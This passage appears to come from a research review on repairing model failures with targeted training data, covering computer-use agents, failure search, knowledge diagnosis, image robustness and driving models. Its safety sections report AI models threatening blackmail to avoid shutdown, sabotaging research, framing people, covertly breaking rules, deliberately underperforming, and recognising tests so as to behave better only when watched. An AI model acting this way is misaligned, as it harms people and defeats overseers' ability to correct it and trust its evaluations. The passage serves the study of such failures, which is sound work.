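Their method starts with a few tasks for one program, such as a spreadsheet. A small student model and a larger teacher model both attempt each task. The method keeps the tasks where the teacher succeeds and the student fails, which removes most tasks that are impossible or badly set up. A language model summarises the student's mistakes in a report and writes new tasks, some aimed at those mistakes and some exploring other features of the program. The cycle then repeats.

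Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the steps where the two models would act differently, raising the probability of the teacher's action relative to the student's. The training loss counts only the command if the student chose the right kind of action but clicked in the wrong place, and also counts its description of what it meant to do if it chose the wrong kind of action. The training doesn't directly alter the student's reasoning in either case.

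Across eight programs in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, this raised the average success rate of one student, EvoCUA-8B, from 50.7% to 62.2%, and that of another, OpenCUA-7B, from 37.7% to 48.7%. The researchers then swapped the reports, so that each student trained on tasks that targeted another model's mistakes.

| Success rate (%) | Spreadsheet | Slides | Video player | Code editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
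| OpenCUA-7B before training | 11.9 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 51.3 |
| After training on EvoCUA-8B's failures | 9.9 | 27.5 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| After training on its own failures | 19.2 | 36.9 | 47.1 | 62.3 |
| EvoCUA-8B before training | 28.1 | 37.7 | 45.7 | 51.3 |
| After training on OpenCUA-7B's failures | 39.0 | 43.3 | 47.1 | 73.9 |
| After training on its own failures | 41.1 | 50.4 | 56.9 | 72.5 |

Training on a model's own failures helped more than training on another model's failures in every case but one. The exception was the code editor, where the two scores correspond to only one success's difference, 51 versus 50 in 69 attempts. On three of the four programs, OpenCUA-7B performed slightly worse after training on another model's failures than with no training. EvoCUA-8B benefited from OpenCUA-7B's failures, perhaps because many things the weaker OpenCUA-7B fails at are also hard for EvoCUA-8B.

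The weakness report also mattered. On the same four programs, EvoCUA-8B averaged 40.7% before training and 55.2% with the full method. Without the report, it reached 48.8% when the researchers generated all the tasks at once and 45.7% when they repeated the cycle, so repeated exploration did not help by itself.

The choice of training method made about as much difference as the choice of tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same targeted data gave 45.5%, and DPO on the whole response gave 45.6%. An equal budget of existing, human-checked examples, chosen without regard to the student's failures, gave 46.5%. The targeted data therefore had no advantage over general data until the researchers also restricted training to the faulty part of each action. A developer who copied only the data collection might see little benefit.

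A stronger teacher improved the student's results only up to a point. Kimi K2.5 succeeded on 63.8% of the spreadsheet tasks and EvoCUA-32B on 51.1%, but students trained with either one reached the same 41.1%. A student trained with a weaker teacher, which succeeded on 36.2%, reached 30.5%.

The main experiments test each specialised agent only on the program it trained for. The repairs carry over to new tasks in that program, but these results do not show whether training on the spreadsheet program also helps with slides.

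### When more failure examples stop helping

Kim and colleagues found that success on both the spreadsheet and the code editor rose over the first few rounds of targeted task generation and then fell. They suggest that the later tasks no longer matched the student's remaining weaknesses.

In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar peak when they trained on failures from an automated search. The search starts with questions from five benchmarks, and a language model writes new ones, either to look for unfamiliar topics or to vary a question that the target model got wrong. The question-writing model can search the web and run code to check its answers. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the questions answerable and about the same share of reference answers correct.

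To decide which earlier question to build on, the search gives each candidate a score:

score = failure rate + β · √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the search has visited that question, N is the number of visits to the question above it in the search tree, and β sets how much the search favours less-tried options. Suppose N is 12 and β is 1. A question that produced failures on 6 of 10 visits scores 0.6 + 0.50 = 1.10, and one that produced a failure on 1 of 2 visits scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61. The search picks the second question despite its lower failure rate, because two visits are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

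The researchers trained two models on different numbers of examples, mixing failures with questions each model already answered correctly so that it would keep answering those correctly. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on difficult questions from the search rose up to about 150 to 200 training examples, then levelled off or fell slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger sets contain too many near-copies of the same failures. Accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same.

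This is weaker evidence than the CRAFT experiment. The difficult test questions came from the same search as the training questions. Because the search makes variants by changing names and details, a test question might differ very little from one in the training set. The researchers also chose test questions that the original model had mostly failed, so some scores could rise on a second attempt without any real improvement. They describe no comparison with training on the same number of random questions.

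The peak is also specific to this set-up. CRAFT used 1,000 examples and EvalTree used 128, and neither experiment varied the number to find the best. The number of examples at which gains stop probably depends on how varied the failures are, since 200 variants of ten mistakes may teach a model less than 200 separate mistakes.

### One weakness with several causes

Developers may not know what data to add even when they have an accurate list of a model's weaknesses. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that have to learn facts from a set of documents. Suppose a model wrongly answers a question about when staff must report a data leak. It may never have learned the rule, may have learned it but be unable to recall it reliably, or may recall it but fail to apply it to the case in the question. More documents would help with the first problem,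 recall practice with the second and worked cases with the third.

When the causes of a weakness need different data, a method that selects data based only on the weakness will sometimes select the wrong kind. In a hypothetical case, half of a model's failures come from missing facts and half from applying facts poorly. If documents fix 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and worked cases fix 10% of the first and 60% of the second, using either one for everything fixes 35% of the failures. Matching the data to the cause fixes 60%.

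Jiang and colleagues looked for such mixtures by testing the same facts in different ways. When a model could not fill in a missing fact, it still picked the right answer from a list 37.8% of the time. Some of these may be lucky guesses, although the researchers rotated the options' positions to reduce this. Of the topics where the model failed to apply its knowledge, it could recall all the related facts tested in 13.3% and neither recognised nor recalled them in 29.1%.

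They then built a method called Recursive Knowledge Improvement, which tests the model on six abilities, from recognising a fact to applying it, and uses the results to choose the type of training for weak topics. It repeats the tests after each round of training. They compared the method with simpler rules on 600 questions about a company's safety and compliance documents, using a small Qwen model.

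| How to choose the training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 17.4 |
| Practice in accessing facts, for every weak topic | 23.2 |
| Random choice | 29.3 |
| Diagnose the model once and reuse the result | 39.0 |
| Practice in using facts, for every weak topic | 48.0 |
| Train once on all the data | 50.5 |
| Use the weak topics alone | 53.8 |
| Use the weak topics and a new diagnosis each round | 58.9 |

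Choosing training data by weak topics scored only 3.3 points higher than training on all the data, or about 20 of the 600 questions. Repeating the diagnosis each round added another 5.2 points. The scores of the simpler rules also depend on the test. Practice in using facts beat practice in accessing them by so much partly because most of the questions required the model to use what it knew.

The most useful result for developers may be that reusing the first diagnosis scored almost 15 points lower than ignoring the diagnosis and looking only at weak topics. A model can change even when its score on a topic stays the same. Among the topics where the model still failed application questions after the first round, the share where it recalled all the tested facts rose from 12.2% to 40.9%. More recall practice would have been largely wasted on the topics where recall was already complete.

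On a public benchmark of questions that combine several facts, the full method scored 32.7%, compared with 26.8% for the best of six other ways to generate training data. The researchers compared selection rules in detail only on the company documents, so that comparison needs repeating on other data. They also studied how models learn new facts, and didn't test whether the same diagnosis would help with distractors, typos or unfamiliar wording.

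### Failures that more data would not fix

Sometimes the cause of a failure lies outside the training data, as with the missing stop signal behind the low BBH score. Li and colleagues traced that failure by labelling each test question by the information it provides, the type of task, the operations that solve it and the form the answer must take. The failures had the form of the answer in common.

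They applied the same labels to a second weakness, in competition mathematics, and this time the data was the cause. The model did badly on particular combinations of operations, such as keeping track of constraints while counting cases. Some combinations were harder for it than its results on pairs of operations would predict, so testing each operation separately would have missed them. The researchers selected synthetic problems that used the combinations the model handled worst, and limited how often any problem could appear.

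After training on these, the model solved eight of the 30 problems (26.67%) in each of the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions at least once in 128 attempts, up from two (6.67%) for 2025 and none for 2026. General scores hardly changed. But at least for 2026, the starting score comes from before the model trained on any of this data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of targeting from that of extra mathematics practice. Solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts is also an unstable measure, as *Phantom Gains* showed.

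A low score can reflect a fault in the test. Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and looked for skills on which GPT-4 ranked unexpectedly low. One was communication on ethical and sensitive subjects, where much weaker models ranked above it. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the requests involving this skill as toxic, compared with 4.7% overall. When only one of the two responses was toxic, voters chose it 87% of the time. GPT-4 ranked low largely because it refused such requests, so training data aimed at raising its rank would have taught it to comply.

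## Experiments on safety training aimed at observed misbehaviour

Developers also repair bad behaviour, such as an AI agent blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. Here the failure slice is a kind of situation, and the added data shows the model handling it well. The improvement must transfer to new situations, because developers cannot list every situation in which a model could do harm. Transfer is also harder to measure here than with fog or bar exams, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

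### An early experiment with violent stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) improved a classifier that filters the output of a story generator. The classifier reads three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and should reject the fourth if it adds an injury to a character. The researchers used three methods to find injuries the classifier missed, and retrained it after each one.

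1. Contractors wrote stories to fool it, which gave 1,492 labelled training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased successful ones, which gave 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which gave 4,904.

Each time, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples, so every version trained on 166,210 examples. With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. On newly collected ordinary text, every version missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries. Retraining therefore did no visible harm there, but the original had almost no room to improve.

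The final classifier had trained on examples from both kinds of attack, so those times mostly show robustness to familiar attacks. The intermediate versions are better evidence of transfer. They had trained on no tool-assisted examples, but contractors using the tool still took longer to fool them than to fool the original. The additional training also doesn't seem to have created many new weaknesses, because stories that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often.

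The training sets were the same size, so extra data can't explain the gains, but the mix of examples also changed. About 10% of the ordinary examples contained injuries, compared with 21% to 62% of the new ones, so the final set had roughly a quarter more injuries than the first. A control set with more injuries from ordinary examples would have shown how much this mattered. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, using different tactics from the contractors, they found more blatant injuries that the classifiers missed.

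### The blackmail test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced a broader version of this problem in 2025. Its researchers had put models from several companies in fictional ethical dilemmas, and the models sometimes did serious harm. In one dilemma, a model that handles an organisation's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Other dilemmas gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

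Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of training data to stop this:

- Cases like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The training examples show the AI declining.
- Advice. Here a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI what to do. In one example, a security engineer at a power company asks how much of the grid an automatic defence should be able to disrupt without human approval. The AI suggests ways to speed up approval but leaves the number to the people responsible for the grid.
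- Documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. They imitate blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts.
- Stories in which an AI behaves well. None were specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

The first two sets produced these results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over the three dilemmas. A token is a word or part of a word.

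| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Cases like the test | 30 million | 15 |
| Cases like the test, better answers | 29 million | 3 |
| Cases like the test, better answers | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice | 3 million | about 1 |

The second row is surprising because each of its roughly 10,000 examples showed an AI resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test. The researchers got the better answers in the third row by giving Claude extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They then removed the instructions from the training data. The AI made an acceptable choice in both sets of answers, but it explained the ethics of that choice more often in the third row's set.

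The advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, even though it contained only conversations and the test requires the model to act on its own using software tools.

### Results on the separate audits

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on this audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of such cases, so the amount of data can't explain its advantage.

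Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled one.

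The advice data had better answers as well as being less similar, so this result does not show that less similar data transfers better, which would be the opposite of what Mintun and colleagues found for corruptions. After drafting each answer, Claude rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution at hand. Without this step, training on advice about dilemmas only reduced harmful choices from 22% of cases to 19%.

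The researchers describe this rewriting step only for the advice data. It would be fairer to rewrite the test-like answers the same way and rerun the audit. A matched control of ordinary conversations unrelated to ethics, rewritten with equal care, would also help.

The documents and stories together also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result is not directly comparable with the table, because it covers only blackmail and the models started from an earlier stage of training. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut harmful choices by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

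### Why the less similar data might carry over

Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour came from a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. In an unfamiliar setting, the model may fall back on what it learned from the internet, where many stories feature dangerous AIs. In one dilemma, the model was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this account is right, more varied data should help even if it contains no new moral lessons. The researchers tested this by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety exercises. Although the tools were useless for the tasks, the model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas.

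The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares gaps in the training set to lakes surrounded by training data. A model that has seen forks with three and five prongs will probably recognise one with four. Smaller gaps should also help with alignment, but the post says it is unclear how much.

A second explanation is that the model learns the reasons for good behaviour, which apply in more situations than any single action. The drop from 15% to 3% supports this, because the main change was in how the AI explained its choices. But the better answers may also have differed in other ways, such as length or care.

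The training may instead change the model's general character. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier documents can determine what a model learns from the same examples. They trained one model on documents that attributed a preference for certain cheeses to their low price, and another on documents that attributed it to a liking for American things. Both models then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

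They then tried the method on dilemmas like Anthropic's, using two open models from the Qwen family.

| Harmful choices (%) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68 | 54 |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5 | 7 |

These documents were closer to the test than Kutasov and colleagues' stories because they discussed how an AI should think about its own replacement. With enough example conversations, written reasoning alone also brought Qwen3-32B close to zero.

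Li and colleagues also compared two ways of extending a set of five rules, either explaining each rule or adding many more detailed rules of about the same total length. Both reduced harmful choices, but explanations were better at preventing the model from twisting its safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this fault fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. Explanations therefore seem to help, but some of the benefit may come simply from more detailed guidance.

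Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, model mathematically when correcting an agent in some situations changes what it does in others. The agent follows its training in the trained situations and acts on its bias everywhere else. During training, it chooses a new bias to minimise a weighted average of its losses as judged by the old bias and by the new one.

A simple version uses squared losses, equal weights and a single bias across all situations. Suppose the right action is 0, the agent's bias is 10 and developers can train a tenth of situations. If they prescribe action a there, the new bias is

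b = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × a

Prescribing the right action, 0, lowers the bias only to 9, while prescribing −5 lowers it to 8.5. Prescribing −5 makes the agent wrong by 5 in the trained situations, but the average squared error over all situations is lower than with 0, at about 67.5 instead of 72.9. Gao and Wolitzky find that the best training generally overcorrects like this. But if the agent can have any pattern of biases across situations, the benefit of transfer disappears, and developers do best to prescribe the right action in each trained situation. Whether a repair spreads therefore depends on how much a model's behaviour in different situations has a common cause, which only experiments can establish.

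A useful experiment would independently vary the two factors that differ between Kutasov and colleagues' datasets. Researchers would train models on test-like cases and on advice, each with and without explained reasons, keeping the amount of text and the rewriting the same. Both explained sets should improve the audit if reasons matter most, while a varied set should improve it even without explanations if coverage matters most. To test the effect of character, researchers could repeat the training on models first trained on different sets of documents, as Li and colleagues did in their cheese experiment.

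### Do the effects of documents last?

The training that models go through after such documents could undo their effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that models kept their improvement through reinforcement learning and improved further. But the reinforcement learning used exercises aimed at preventing harm, which were likely to have a similar effect.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results than Anthropic's work. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in settings similar to the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason. On more realistic conversations and agent tasks, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The documents, the model and the later training all differed from Anthropic's,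 so we can't tell which difference explains the disagreement. Developers should at least repeat their tests after the last stage of training.

### When a model recognises the test

A model can also score better because it has learned to recognise tests. Suppose it makes harmful choices in 20% of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it identifies as tests. If it identifies half of the tests, its measured rate of harmful choices is 10%. If training raises that share to 95%, the measured rate falls to 1%, even though its behaviour in actual use hasn't changed.

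This concern is especially relevant to Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, attributes this to the model recognising when it was being tested. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on thousands of invented dilemmas, which may have taught it to recognise them. That could help explain why such training improves test results more than audit results, although nobody has shown that this is a reason.

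Anthropic's interpretability team examined whether Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves less when it recognises that it is being tested. The team steered the model, changing its internal activations as it ran, to make it less likely to treat a situation as a test. If misbehaviour returns under steering, the model had been avoiding some of it because it recognised the test.

The most direct evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. The training targeted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers taught OpenAI's o3 model a set of principles against such behaviour and trained it to reason about them before acting. Across 26 held-out tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

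That is much broader transfer than Anthropic got from its test-like cases, and it again came from training on principles. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it caused part of the drop.

Kutasov and colleagues reduced one form of this problem by using models whose initial training predated publication of the blackmail test, so their initial training data could not have described it. The models could still have detected that a scenario was contrived. The audit may have the same weakness, since a model can also learn to recognise audits.

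Researchers often check whether a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

### How often safety repairs generalise

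Safety training aimed at known failures can reduce misbehaviour beyond the tests used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also reduced misbehaviour on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and in audits with longer conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For each failure, the agents had to improve results on several benchmarks at once, which may have favoured methods that did not depend on the form of any one test.

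Lindsey is more pessimistic overall. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the judgement of a team that investigates such failures, and he gives no failure rate. But he wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and Anthropic had used that work's methods on every model released since Opus 4.5. The advice and document results are therefore good evidence that a safety fix can generalize beyond its target, but developers should not assume that a new one will.

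## Comparisons across many models and evidence from systems in use

Most of the experiments so far changed the training data for a handful of models and tested them on a few kinds of input. Researchers can also run hundreds of existing models on the same tests. This can show whether models that are robust to artificial corruptions are also robust to natural changes, such as photographs from a new source. Because the models differ in size, design and training data all at once, these comparisons can't show what made a model robust.

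### Effective robustness

More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, even if nobody has tried to make them robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on ordinary data predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

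Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on ordinary pictures and acc₂ is its accuracy on shifted ones. The function β gives the typical accuracy on shifted pictures for a model with a given accuracy on ordinary ones. The researchers estimated β by rescaling both accuracies to make their relationship close to linear, then fitting a line to the results of 78 models with standard ImageNet training.

Suppose models that score 76% on ordinary pictures typically score 63% on shifted ones, and models that score 80% typically score 68%. A repair raises one model's accuracy from 76% to 80% on ordinary pictures and from 63% to 70% on shifted ones. Its shifted accuracy has risen by seven points, but five of those are expected from the rise in ordinary accuracy, so its effective robustness is two points.

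A model can also have high effective robustness because the repair has damaged its ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data. On one test with video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

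### A weak link between corruptions and natural changes

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some of these were natural tests, which used unaltered pictures. ImageNetV2, for example, is a new test set that researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most training methods designed for robustness did not change this relationship. Models with high effective robustness on corruptions did not reliably have it on ImageNetV2 (the correlation was 0.24). For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

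These correlations may be low partly because there was little to predict. Among the more accurate models, even the best were only about two points above the line on ImageNetV2. The natural shift in this test may also be smaller than the scores suggest. Models lose 11 to 14 points on it, but a later analysis that corrected for biases in how the pictures were selected estimated a loss of only 3.6 points.

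Robustness to some individual corruptions predicted natural robustness better than average robustness across all of them. Models that handled brightness changes or Gaussian blur well tended to do better on new datasets. But models trained on those two corruptions had little effective robustness on those datasets, so a developer who added blurred images to the training data because of the correlation might have gained almost nothing.

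Training on much larger datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it narrowed the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 million pictures was slightly below the line. To test the effect of quantity, the researchers trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, from a half to a thirty-second of its size. Accuracy fell with less data, but effective robustness stayed the same. The amount of data alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gains, at least at this scale, and the variety of the larger datasets may matter more.

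ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. A test built from one model's mistakes can be unusually hard for that model and much easier for slightly better ones, so rapid progress on such a test is weak evidence of general robustness.

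### Cases where augmentation does help

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that augmentation clearly helped with some natural changes in images. They collected ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and compared versions of ResNet-50 that differed mainly in how they were trained.

| Error (%) | Ordinary photographs | Renditions |
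|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| Stylised pictures | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| Ten times as much labelled data | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 |

DeepAugment with AugMix cut error on renditions by 10.7 points without improving accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a general improvement in accuracy can't explain the gain. The comparison used the same network, which makes it better evidence of cause than a correlation across unrelated models. Simple noise reduced error much less, which suggests that the kind of augmentation mattered, not just training on altered pictures.

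The researchers also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every approach that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix again did best.

But augmentation barely helped with other natural changes. A network trained on North American storefronts made errors on 27.2% of new ones from the same region and 56.7% of French ones. AugMix reduced the error on French storefronts to 55.4%, while DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On fashion photographs that varied in viewpoint, zoom and how much of the clothing was visible, AugMix raised the average score from 55.1 to 57.3. It raised the score on ordinary fashion photographs slightly more, from 77.6 to 80.4, so the gain on the varied photographs isn't evidence of extra robustness.

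Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation mainly stops networks from relying too much on texture. Paintings and blur change texture, whereas French storefronts differ in architecture and design. This explanation also fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation helps most with image changes similar to the augmentations used, and the gains Gao and colleagues achieved on wildlife and tumour images by varying the details that differ between cameras or hospitals.

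The conflict with the larger comparison is therefore smaller than it first appears. Taori and colleagues also examined ImageNet-R and measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. Augmentation works on renditions and blur but hardly works on changes of place and viewpoint, and the two groups mostly disagree about how much to generalise from the first kind of shift to the second.

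### Which corruptions predict natural robustness

The link also depends on which corruptions a benchmark contains. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, sorted 40 corruptions by how far training on one helps with another. For each pair, they compared an ordinary network, m₀, with networks m₁ and m₂ trained on corruption 1 and corruption 2:

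overlap = max{0, ½ · [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(m₀)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(m₀)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(m₀)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(m₀)) ]}

R₁(m) is network m's accuracy under corruption 1 divided by its accuracy on clean pictures, and R₂(m) is the same ratio for corruption 2. Suppose corruption 1 is blur and corruption 2 is noise. Suppose also that training on blur raises R₁ by 0.40, while training on noise raises it by 0.10, a quarter as much, and that training on noise raises R₂ by 0.30, while training on blur raises it by 0.15, half as much. The overlap is the average of these two fractions, 0.375.

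Clustering the corruptions by these scores produced six categories. Five are easy to interpret: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts such as noise, and colour distortions. The sixth is a mixture. Across 21 other networks, the average correlation between robustness to one corruption and robustness to another was 0.67 when both came from the same category and 0.10 when they did not.

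The researchers then built thousands of small benchmarks and checked how well each one predicted the drop in accuracy on five natural tests, including ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

| Corruptions in the benchmark | Average correlation with natural tests |
|---|---|
| 6, from two categories | 0.668 |
| 6, from three categories | 0.694 |
| 6, from all six categories | 0.716 |
| 12, from four categories | 0.720 |
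| 12, from all six categories | 0.740 |
| 18, from all six categories | 0.748 |

Corruption benchmarks predicted natural robustness better when they were broader and more balanced. With 12 corruptions, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 when some categories had many more corruptions than others. Two existing benchmarks, one of them ImageNet-C, had average correlations of 0.65 and 0.70. However, they predicted robustness on ImageNetV2 better than the new benchmarks did, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

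These correlations are not comparable with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. Laugros and colleagues measured robustness as the drop in accuracy from ordinary to changed pictures, which doesn't fully remove the effect of general accuracy. They say they checked that the networks had comparable accuracy on ordinary pictures, but the networks ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a far larger one trained on extra data. Better networks tend to lose less on every kind of test, which raises all the correlations. With 21 networks, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.1. Comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than this error suggests because they use the same networks, but other networks could still change the ranking.

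A benchmark with several kinds of noise mostly measures robustness to noise, so developers can check a repair better by testing it on a few corruptions from each category.

### Corruptions that models have already seen

These comparisons all assume that the test corruptions are new to the model. That was reasonable when most models trained only on ImageNet, but developers now train many models on huge collections of web pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed the problem with renditions, which ImageNet excludes but Instagram includes. A network trained on Instagram pictures may recognise a painted dog because it has seen many painted dogs.

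Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about ImageNet-C in *LAION-C*. They easily found examples of noise, blur, bad weather and compression in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web pictures. These corruptions are no longer held out for a model trained on such data, so high scores may reflect exposure rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar changes.

The researchers replaced ImageNet-C's distortions with six new ones that should be rare on the web. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, and tested 58 vision models. The models' scores were high and close together on ImageNet-C, but lower and much more varied on the new benchmark.

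The lower scores on the new benchmark don't prove that exposure during training explains the high scores on ImageNet-C. The researchers set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or one of the models could only guess, so the new benchmark would probably be harder even for a model that had seen neither set. They also found that the features of LAION's pictures were closer to those of ImageNet-C than to those of the new benchmark, but stronger distortions in the new benchmark could produce the same difference. A direct test would be to train one model on web pictures and another on the same pictures with the noisy and blurry ones removed.

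Nineteen people classified the distorted pictures in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. These distortions hardly occur on the web, so exposure can't fully explain the results either, and the best models must have some ability to handle new distortions.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify. They took a large model already trained on LAION and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the six distortions.

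| Distortion | What it does | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent line segments | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips and colour channels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with overlapping shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
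| Stickers | Covers it with patches of other pictures | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| None | Ordinary photographs | 99.8 | 99.2 |

This shows that targeted training can greatly improve accuracy on a known failure, even in a model that has already seen a huge variety of pictures. But the model was trained and tested on the same distortions, so the result doesn't measure transfer to new ones. Training on five distortions and testing on the sixth would have done so. The drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs was small, but it quadrupled the error rate, from 0.2% to 0.8%. Li and colleagues present the experiment only as a check that the benchmark is solvable, and advise against using the benchmark for training.

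### Repairs tested on a real car

Benchmarks of still images also don't test what happens when a model's mistakes affect its next inputs. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, repaired driving models that failed when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. They inserted pedestrians and vehicles into reconstructions of real streets and generated training examples in which a rule-based driver slowed and stopped.

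The method sorts these scenes into four difficulty levels by how much time the car has to react. After each round of training, it measures the failure rate m at each level b and gives that level this share of the next round's scenes:

q(b) = m(b) / Σ m(b′)

If the failure rates are 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, the levels get about 46%, 31%, 15% and 8% of the new scenes. (A small minimum ensures that no level gets none.)

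The researchers compared ways of dividing the scenes for the model ReCogDrive, keeping the number of training steps the same. They scored each way by the share of the model's planned paths that would avoid the pedestrian.

| How they divided the new scenes | Collision-free plans (%) |
|---|---|
| No added training | 39.0 |
| Equally between levels | 69.1 |
| By failures after the first round only | 72.3 |
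| By the latest failures | 75.1 |

The control gained 30 of the 36 points without using the failure rates. The other six came from targeting particular difficulty levels. With 200 test scenes from only 20 streets, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Every version trained on hidden pedestrians, so this control can't show how much ordinary driving data would have helped.

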